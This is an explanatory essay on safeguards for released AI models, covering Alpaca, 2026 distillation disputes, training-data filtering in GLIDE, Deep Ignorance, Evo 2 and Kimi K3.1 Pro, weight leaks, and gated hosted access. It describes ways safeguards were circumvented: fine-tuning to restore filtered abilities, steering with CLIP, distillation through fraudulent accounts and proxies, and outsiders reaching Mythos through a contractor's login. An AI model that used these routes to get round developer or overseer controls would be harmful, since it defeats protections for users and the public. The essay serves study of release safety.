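Stanford protected the demo in three ways. It filtered text with OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for content that breaks OpenAI's usage policies. It also watermarked the output by making the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that gave others some chance of recognising Alpaca's writing with a detection program. The terms banned commercial use and required users to follow LLaMA's licence.

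The filter and the watermark were part of the demo's software, so anyone who ran their own copy of the model could leave them out. Taori and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped mainly to set a good example for other developers. The model itself had little protection because the team had not fine-tuned it to be safe.

Stanford closed the demo on 21 March, eight days after the announcement. AI Business' *That Was Fast* attributed the closure to Alpaca's false answers, but the statement it quoted from Stanford mentions only costs and filters. The team had warned on the first day about false answers. Gizmodo noted that Stanford did not explain exactly what had gone wrong. By early April, more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

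The weights followed on 13 April as a file of differences from LLaMA's, according to the upload history of *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), a page run by Tatsu Lab, Hashimoto's research group. Stanford had asked Meta for guidance on sharing them. The instructions in Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* tell users to obtain LLaMA from Meta, convert it to a standard format and run a short program that combines the two files. This let Stanford share its own work without distributing Meta's. Anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could still rebuild Alpaca, because the program doesn't check whether the user has permission to use LLaMA's weights.

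### Two inherited restrictions

The difference file and the training examples carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes. Stanford was not entirely free to choose looser terms because it had built Alpaca from two companies' products.

Meta's licence for LLaMA's weights allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta considered each application for access individually. Stanford took the licence to cover Alpaca as well, because a fine-tuned version still contains most of what Meta trained. A company could avoid this restriction by applying the recipe to a base model with looser terms.

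OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the training examples, and OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Changing the base model does not remove this problem, because the examples still come from text-davinci-003. But terms of use are a contract, and it is less clear how they bind someone who downloads the examples from Stanford and has no agreement with OpenAI.

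The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a ban "a legal prospect that's never been tested". Discussing the release by Taori and colleagues, he also argued that a company offering wide access to a model, even paid access, lets competitors nearly clone it. "Nearly clone" was an exaggeration in 2023, since Alpaca took so little knowledge from text-davinci-003. AI companies now worry much more about this kind of copying.

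### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 300 times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accepted that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objected that these developers had broken its terms and regional restrictions to build competing products.

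On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies reported that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid where requests came from, and that the Chinese government probably knew. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

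China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' charges as groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry holds that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including those in the United States. The ministry accused the US government of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

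The ministry is right that American companies distil too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US developer Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model. But Thinking Machines could do this legally because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model with permissive terms, so the example doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Calling the technique neutral doesn't answer it either, since the American companies do not object to the technique itself.

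There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, described the evidence as strong in testimony to the US Senate. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, attributes this to training on Claude's text.

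The public evidence that distillation is the core of their strategy is much weaker. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, doubted that it was even the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and stressed that it cannot fully copy a model. Lambert thinks it is useful mainly for early fine-tuning, especially when a developer enters a new field, and matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, and so has some interest in the answer but also first-hand knowledge of the work.

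The published figures count accounts, exchanges and tokens. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. If 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, billions of tokens could help. If Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in computation is right, distillation would give a company with few chips a substantial advantage, but the company would still have to do most of the development work itself.

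People also disagree about how good distilled models are. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Both could be right, since a developer can distil a model and then improve on it by other means.

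Anthropic's warning that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards also needs a qualification. A distilled model does lack the filters and account checks of the original's hosted service, as Alpaca did when people ran it at home. But a student model can learn refusals from the teacher's answers, as Gudibande and colleagues found, although a developer who doesn't want them can remove them from the training examples.

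American companies can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, student models generally learned less from bare answers than from full reasoning, but still learned something from summaries. Companies can also monitor accounts more closely, though Toner warned that this would flag legitimate customers too. Monitoring is likely to work best against large campaigns, because few companies would notice a single customer making a few thousand requests. At 20 examples per request, Stanford could have collected its whole dataset in about 2,600 requests, and Gudibande and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to teach a model one narrow skill.

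## Can filtering the training data make a model safe to publish?

Alpaca's filter and watermark were part of its demo, so they were absent when people ran the model themselves. For GLIDE, OpenAI chose a safeguard that stays with the weights. Before training the public version, it removed pictures of people and many violent or hateful pictures from the training data. A model trained without pictures of people should be bad at drawing them, whoever runs it. OpenAI's tests in December 2021 largely confirmed this, but in 2022 an outside group fine-tuned the model on other pictures and used a caption about people to illustrate the result. Developers still filter training data for this purpose, and how well it works depends mostly on what they remove and how easily someone else can put it back.

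### How GLIDE follows a caption

The full GLIDE model has 3.5 billion weights, about 2.3 billion for the picture and 1.2 billion for the caption. It turns noise into a picture in about 150 steps. That picture is only 64 pixels wide, so a second model with 1.5 billion weights enlarges it to 256.

Left to itself, a model like this follows its caption rather loosely. Nichol and colleagues compared two remedies, and the better one was classifier-free guidance, which two other researchers, Ho and Salimans, had proposed shortly before. After the main training, the GLIDE team trained the model further with 20% of the captions left blank, so that it could predict the noise in a picture with or without a caption. When the model draws, the program makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

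guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + s × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c the caption, ∅ a blank caption, and ε the noise that the model predicts. The user sets the guidance scale, s. At s = 1 the blank predictions cancel out and the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the caption. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it. At s = 3 the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. A higher scale generally gives better pictures but less variety.

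The team also wanted to know whether the large model had been worth training. They trained a small one, with 300 million weights, on the same unfiltered data and asked people to compare pictures from the two. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | Guidance | Photorealism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights | Off | −131.8 | −136.4 |
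| 300 million weights | On (s = 4) | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion weights | Off | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion weights | On (s = 3) | 133.0 | 140.5 |

A model rated d points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. With guidance, the large model leads the smaller one by 133.0 − 28.2 = 104.8 points for photorealism, which means it wins about 65% of the time. It wins about 60% of the time for matching the caption. The smaller size alone therefore kept a real but moderate improvement out of the release.

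Guidance improved photorealism more than size did. It added 160 points to the small model's rating, while making the guided model more than ten times larger added about 105. By these ratings, the small model with guidance would beat the large one without it in 57% of comparisons. OpenAI could withhold the large model's weights, but anyone could read the formula, the guidance scale and the share of blank captions in the paper. Later image generators, including Stable Diffusion, used the same technique.

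### What OpenAI filtered out

OpenAI gathered several hundred million captioned pictures from the internet for the public model and kept about 67 million. It built three filters that relied on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers. CLIP gives a picture and a fitting caption similar lists.

To find people, the researchers labelled several thousand random pictures by hand and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's numerical representations of them. They set it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, and accepted that it would also discard harmless ones. Their first classifier used a coarser version of CLIP and sometimes overlooked people who were in dim light or partly hidden. Using a finer version corrected the mistakes they had noticed.

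They then ran the classifier on 1,024 new pictures, checked the ones it passed, and found no people. That is a good result, but a sample of this size could easily miss them if people appeared in about 0.3% of the pictures that pass. In a collection of 67 million, that would be about 200,000 pictures.

For violence, the researchers searched the collection for words such as "weapon", trained a classifier on a few hundred examples, labelled the pictures it classified with the least confidence, and repeated the process several times. This filter also missed nothing in a sample of 1,024.

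The same kind of search found very few hate symbols, probably because the sources had already removed them. Nichol and colleagues instead used a search engine to collect pictures of swastikas and Confederate flags and trained a classifier on those two symbols. They expected the classifier to have a strong American and Western bias and to leave other hateful symbols in the data.

Filtering also made the model worse at harmless tasks. Both models trained on the full data were much better than the filtered one at combining unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The small unfiltered model had the same number of weights as the filtered one, so size cannot explain that difference. OpenAI did not measure the filtered model's quality in numbers, because the usual test captions often describe people.

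### What the filtered model could still do

Before the release, OpenAI red-teamed the filtered model by having testers try to make it produce pictures it was not supposed to make. They never got a recognisable image of a human. They also compared its output for 30,000 training captions with the original pictures, and found no faithful copies among the closest matches they inspected.

The model still showed biases, although its training pictures contained almost no people. It produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". The prompt "a religious place" usually produced something like a church, and guidance strengthened this tendency. The researchers thought the model might even amplify the biases in its data.

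The model could also still do inpainting, in which a user erases part of a picture and the model fills the gap to fit a caption. Someone who wants to falsify a photograph of a real person may only need to add or remove an object beside them, which a model can do even if it can't generate people. Nichol and colleagues left the misuse of inpainting as an open question.

OpenAI's most revealing test combined the filtered GLIDE model with the public version of CLIP, which was trained on unfiltered data. Hobbyists were already using CLIP to steer image generators, by repeatedly adjusting a half-finished picture so that CLIP scored it as a better match for the caption. When OpenAI steered the filtered GLIDE this way, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery, because CLIP supplied knowledge that GLIDE lacked.

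But the same CLIP worked about as well with an older, publicly downloadable image generator, and that pairing often produced more recognisable pictures. The release therefore carried little marginal risk, meaning risk of harm beyond what existing tools already made possible. This was probably a better argument for publishing the model than the filter was. OpenAI also released a version of CLIP trained on filtered data. On the captions its testers tried, this version was no better than existing public versions at producing violent pictures or pictures of people.

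### LAION's fine-tuned version

The paper does not describe any test of what fine-tuning could restore. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit that assembles large public collections of captioned pictures, published a fine-tuned version of the filtered model, using computing donated by Stability AI. The project page compares OpenAI's model with LAION's on the caption "People are walking with umbrellas in the rain".

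LAION's choice of that caption strongly suggests that its version could now draw people. Nothing on the page suggests that LAION meant any harm. For one version, it removed pictures flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work and deleted slurs from the captions. It seems to have wanted a more useful image generator, and most people who want one expect it to draw people.

OpenAI had no way to prevent this once it had published the weights. Captioned photographs of people are among the easiest training data to find, and the model had already learned light, texture and perspective from 67 million other pictures. The filter made the first months safer, but later in 2022 anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a much stronger model that could draw people from the start. Its weights leaked shortly before their official release.

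### Language models that never read about a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) have since tested filtering much more rigorously on language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, they examined whether it could permanently keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open-weight model. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in whether their training data had been filtered.

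The filter worked in two stages. First, a program flagged any document that contained at least two specialist terms from a list, which was a little over 8% of the main training text. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded everything flagged. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones, which nearly halved the amount removed from that phase. This second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

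To measure the effect without asking dangerous questions, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless facts that tend to go along with dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

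The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the subjects filtered out of their training data. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout and outperformed the alternatives by more than a factor of ten.

The filtered models also held up against fine-tuning that wasn't meant to undo their safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of the best older methods, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might do with its own documents. The same articles had no such effect on the filtered models because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

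This is the best evidence that filtering can last, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A group with more money could continue for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show when the filtering would fail. The models were also weak for their time, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from others it has learned.

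Filtering did not stop the models from using information included in their prompts. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included the summary with the question, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such texts by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could also find and read the papers, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about a single fact that is easy to look up, but less so about a capable model that can find and combine many papers for someone who would struggle to understand them.

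Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, and models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The team also tried to teach the models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the removed papers with wrong information and adding the rewritten papers to the training data. This often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

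### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Filtering has worked less well for Evo 2, an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences the way a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms, including humans, whose cells have a nucleus). They hoped this would make the model useless for designing such viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could fill the gap left by filtering. One measure compared the model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Evo 2 scored 0.034 as published and 0.164 after fine-tuning, close to a comparable model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Fine-tuning on some viruses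 also improved the model's performance on close relatives that were not in the fine-tuning data, but helped much less, or not at all, with more distant ones.

The researchers also got a score of almost 0.16 without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical formula to the model's internal values. They concluded that the model had probably learned some of the unwanted knowledge despite the filter. Their control experiment weakens this conclusion. With the same method, Evo 2 scored only 53% higher than a Llama language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. This puts Llama at about 0.10, so much of Evo 2's score must have come from the examples used to fit the formula rather than from Evo 2 itself.

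Evo 2 is still not a working tool for designing viruses. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and write that the model is not readily exploitable for harm. They tested only one model, and for some questions they had data on only one kind of virus. But they showed that the filter accounted for most of Evo 2's apparent lack of knowledge about mutations, and that someone with the weights could undo much of that effect.

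The gap was easier to fill than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because viruses use the same genetic code as the cells they infect. A model trained on millions of other genomes has already learned most of what applies to viruses. Facts about a particular pathogen are harder to work out from general biology textbooks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot AI applied the idea to one of the strongest open-weight models. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The model got steadily better at breaking into software during this training, although Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training text and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public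 release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

The company also trained a version without these cuts, so it could measure what they achieved. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

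| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the further training had raised the score by 57 points, and filtering removed fewer than 10 of them. The rest, about five-sixths of the gain, came from training that Moonshot had kept.

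Timing is part of the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot built on Kimi K3 and filtered only the data for the later stages, so whatever K3 had already learned about security remained. The larger problem is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and a developer can't remove that skill from a model it wants to sell for programming.

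Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what the world's most capable models could do, and it did not claim to have made the model harmless. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that defenders need models like it, for instance to check old code that nobody has reviewed for security. Maier called the argument serious but noted that outsiders couldn't check the comparison, which rested on Moonshot's own test.

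TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which let outsiders run their own tests. A month later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the model's results on three new cyber ranges, simulated company networks for practising attacks. Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June and makes available only under tight restrictions. Neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

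These results are consistent with Moonshot's claim about its position, since Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. They show that the filtered model was still a capable attacker, but not how much the filtering helped, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version.

Moonshot could reply that K3.1 Pro added little risk because, by its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight model was better at hacking. OpenAI's comparison of GLIDE with an older image generator supports the same kind of argument. The argument was convincing for GLIDE, which was weak and worse than what people already had. It is less convincing when several companies release strong models within months of each other, because each company can point to the others' models while the ability available to everyone keeps rising. AISI found that open-weight models were still about as far behind closed ones as before, but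 that both had become much better at hacking.

### When filtering holds

Filtering works best on specialised facts that the model doesn't need for anything else and that an attacker would have trouble teaching it again. The dangerous parts of biology fit this description fairly well, at least in text. Pictures of people don't, because anyone can collect millions of them. Hacking doesn't either, because a model can work out most hacking techniques from ordinary programming knowledge.

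The developer also has to filter the data before training begins. Doing so took little extra computing in *Deep Ignorance*, but a company that decides to remove a subject from a finished model has to train a new one from scratch or settle for a partial removal, as Moonshot did. Once people have the weights, nobody can stop them from giving the model the missing material as text. A company that hosts its model has more control, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a filtered model and give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of what it left out.

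A developer who relies on filtering should therefore publish how the model compares with an unfiltered version, and how much of the difference remains after a determined attempt to remove it by fine-tuning. OpenAI published neither measurement for GLIDE's ability to draw people. Moonshot published the first for hacking. Only *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering by a team with no product to launch, reported both.

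## Can research-only weights be kept from spreading?

Filtering changes what a model can do for everyone who has it. A developer can instead choose who receives the weights, usually under a research-only licence that forbids commercial use. Meta did this with LLaMA in February 2023, but the weights leaked a week later and anyone could download them. Such a leak is likely when thousands of people have copies, and nobody can reverse it. In 2026, companies whose models have dangerous abilities still choose their users, but they keep the weights on servers they control.

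### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study very large models. It invited applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and decided on them case by case. It chose a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

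Approved applicants could download the weights and keep them. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), a download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March, one week after Meta began taking requests. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per weight, the four models together took up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own research page on GitHub, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

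Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta also demanded the removal of a copy one user had uploaded, calling it unauthorised and a copyright infringement. The user's page went offline, and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned others not to upload the weights. Such requests work on websites that want to stay within the law, but they had little effect on the torrent.

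On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the leaked LLaMA weights on a laptop without a powerful GPU. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from 14 gigabytes to about 4 but made it somewhat less accurate. Three days later Stanford announced Alpaca, and hobbyists were soon running it on phones.

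Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had little access to the model while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly complains that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence, as Stanford did when it held back Alpaca's weights pending talks with Meta. The article concludes that openness does more good than restriction.

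The complaint is mostly fair, but the licence probably still held back commercial use, because a company that built a product on leaked weights risked a lawsuit. It did nothing to stop spammers and fraudsters, who were the people Meta's critics worried about.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected to wide distribution itself, arguing that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each one that spreads widely gives someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. Anthropic competes with Meta and sells hosted access, which gives Clark an interest in this view. The argument still holds for strong models, and a research-only licence doesn't remove the risk once the weights are out.

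### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and that it seemed not to have meaningfully assessed that risk. They also complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would agree to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money.

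That comparison was a little unfair, since LLaMA was a research model that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, let alone to refuse them. The senators also called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", although Meta had at least vetted applicants. Their questions were better. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. They wanted answers by 15 June.

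Zuckerberg declined to discuss the letter with VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Later that month, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Meta released it on 18 July as Llama 2. Its licence let most companies use the model commercially for free, and only those with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

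In less than five months, Meta went from vetting individual researchers to encouraging businesses to build on its models. It is hard to tell how much the leak contributed to this change. The leak showed that vetting didn't work and that many programmers wanted to build on LLaMA. But Meta also had commercial reasons. The senators pointed out that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's success.

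### Stable Diffusion and Miqu

Stability AI planned a staged release for Stable Diffusion in 2022. It first offered the image generator through a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. The company published them soon afterward, so the leak made them available only a little early, but it shortened the time to look for problems. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so the planned interval was probably too short even without the leak.

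In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an early Mistral model. Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access and said the leaked copy carried a watermark. Mistral had shared the model for business, not research, but the weakness was the same as Meta's because other people had the file on their computers. A watermark can help a company trace a leaked copy, but it can't stop people from downloading it.

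There seems to have been no confirmed leak of restricted weights in 2025 or 2026. That may be because security has improved, or because developers now have less reason to offer restricted downloads. They tend either to publish a model's weights for everyone, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or to keep them private and sell hosted access.

### How likely is a leak?

Solaiman notes that approved researchers often work in the same circles and can share a screen, lend a password or send the weights, and that the developer cannot fully monitor any of this. Any one of these researchers could make the model public.

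A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose *n* people receive the weights, and each of them leaks the file with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a given person doesn't leak is 1 − *p*, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| People with the weights | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
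|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

If each of 3,000 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. To bring that down to 10%, the developer would have to cut the list to about 105 people or find 3,000 who each had only a 1 in 28,500 chance of leaking, and no application form can select people that reliably.

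The relevant number is how many people can open the file, which may be much larger than the number of approvals. If a developer approves 40 laboratories and 75 people at each can open the file, 3,000 people have access. The last row of the table then applies, although the developer may be thinking of the first.

The figures for *p* are invented, and the formula assumes that people behave independently, which is not quite true because people in the same laboratory share habits, passwords and security rules. In an extreme case, the 3,000 people would work in 100 laboratories of 30, and either everyone in a laboratory would leak or no one would. If each person's probability of leaking is still 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak falls from 95% to 9.5%, though a leak would involve 30 people at once.

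Unequal risks, by contrast, make a leak more likely. If 3 of the 3,000 recipients are certain to leak and the rest never would, the average risk is still 0.1%, but a leak is certain. A developer therefore gains more by excluding a few careless or hostile applicants than by making everybody slightly more careful. The formula also leaves out how long people keep the file. Someone who keeps it for five years has more opportunities to lose it than someone who deletes it after a month. Nor does the formula include the risk that a hacker steals the file from a recipient.

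Tracing can lower *p*. A developer could make tiny changes to some of the weights in each copy, so that a leaked file identifies the person who received it. Someone who expects to be caught, and to lose their job or their access to later models, is less likely to leak on purpose. Tracing does less to prevent accidental leaks and theft, and a skilled leaker might obscure the marks by altering the weights. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) also warn in their catalogue of AI risks, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify as more people gain access.

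### Why nobody can undo a leak

A copied model works exactly as well as the original. The developer can persuade websites to delete it, but can't find the copies on private hard drives, and any one of those is enough to start a new torrent. The developer also can't fix a flaw in those copies, as it could in a hosted model.

A leak can also make products that use the same model less secure. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that people with the weights can more easily work out attacks on those products, for example by searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. They can test as many inputs as they like on their own machines, where the company can't see the attempts, and use only the successful ones on the hosted product.

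Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, and it can be useful in two situations. Weights shared with a small group may never leak. With a larger group, gating may delay the leak, which helps if defenders use the time to prepare or if better models soon make the leaked one unimportant. Meta's gating delayed the leak by a week, which was hardly enough time for a researcher to apply, receive the model and design an experiment.

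### Strong models open only to selected users

In 2026 some companies have restricted access to models because the models are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These are commercial models rather than research releases, but their developers face a similar problem in that they want some outsiders to use the models and others not to. Unlike Meta, they keep the weights and give approved users hosted access.

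Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calls it the company's strongest model, with leading cybersecurity abilities. At first only some cyber defenders could use it. Google planned to add more through an early-access scheme. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the scheme gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies access so that they can strengthen their defences before new threats arrive.

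Google's conditions are much stricter than Meta's were for LLaMA. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that applicants go through a background check and may give access only to their own security teams. Those teams must use a phishing-resistant login and may not pass their access to anyone else, and Google's terms require a record of their use. The scheme has more than 650 partners. If each had five people using the model, there would be more than 3,250 users, so even careful vetting would leave a considerable chance that someone breaks the rules.

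Google restricted Carbon for 13 days, then opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Stable Diffusion's hosted period was about as long, but a leak ended it, whereas Google could choose when to open Carbon.

Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models for longer. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to find and repair flaws in important software. On the day of the announcement, a few people in a private group on Discord, a chat service, reportedly also gained access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's online address from what it knew of Anthropic's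 earlier practices, some of which had been exposed in a breach of the AI training company Mercor.

The group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, according to the report, but it had used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic was investigating, and a spokesperson said in SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* that the incident had affected only the contractor's systems, not Anthropic's own.

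Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked". The group could send requests to Mythos only while the login and the address worked. The incident still shows a limit of hosted access, because a company can cut off an intruder only after it notices one. Logs help only if a person or program checks them soon enough. The company also cannot take back what the intruder has learned by then, such as a flaw in somebody else's software.

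David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The calculation above supports this. Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. That is possible, but the group had a contractor's login and made a lucky guess, and Lindner offered no evidence that anyone else had done the same.

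### When access can be withdrawn

Events in June showed how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, available to everyone. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to withdraw access, citing national security. Anthropic then suspended public access, and two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted for the time being.

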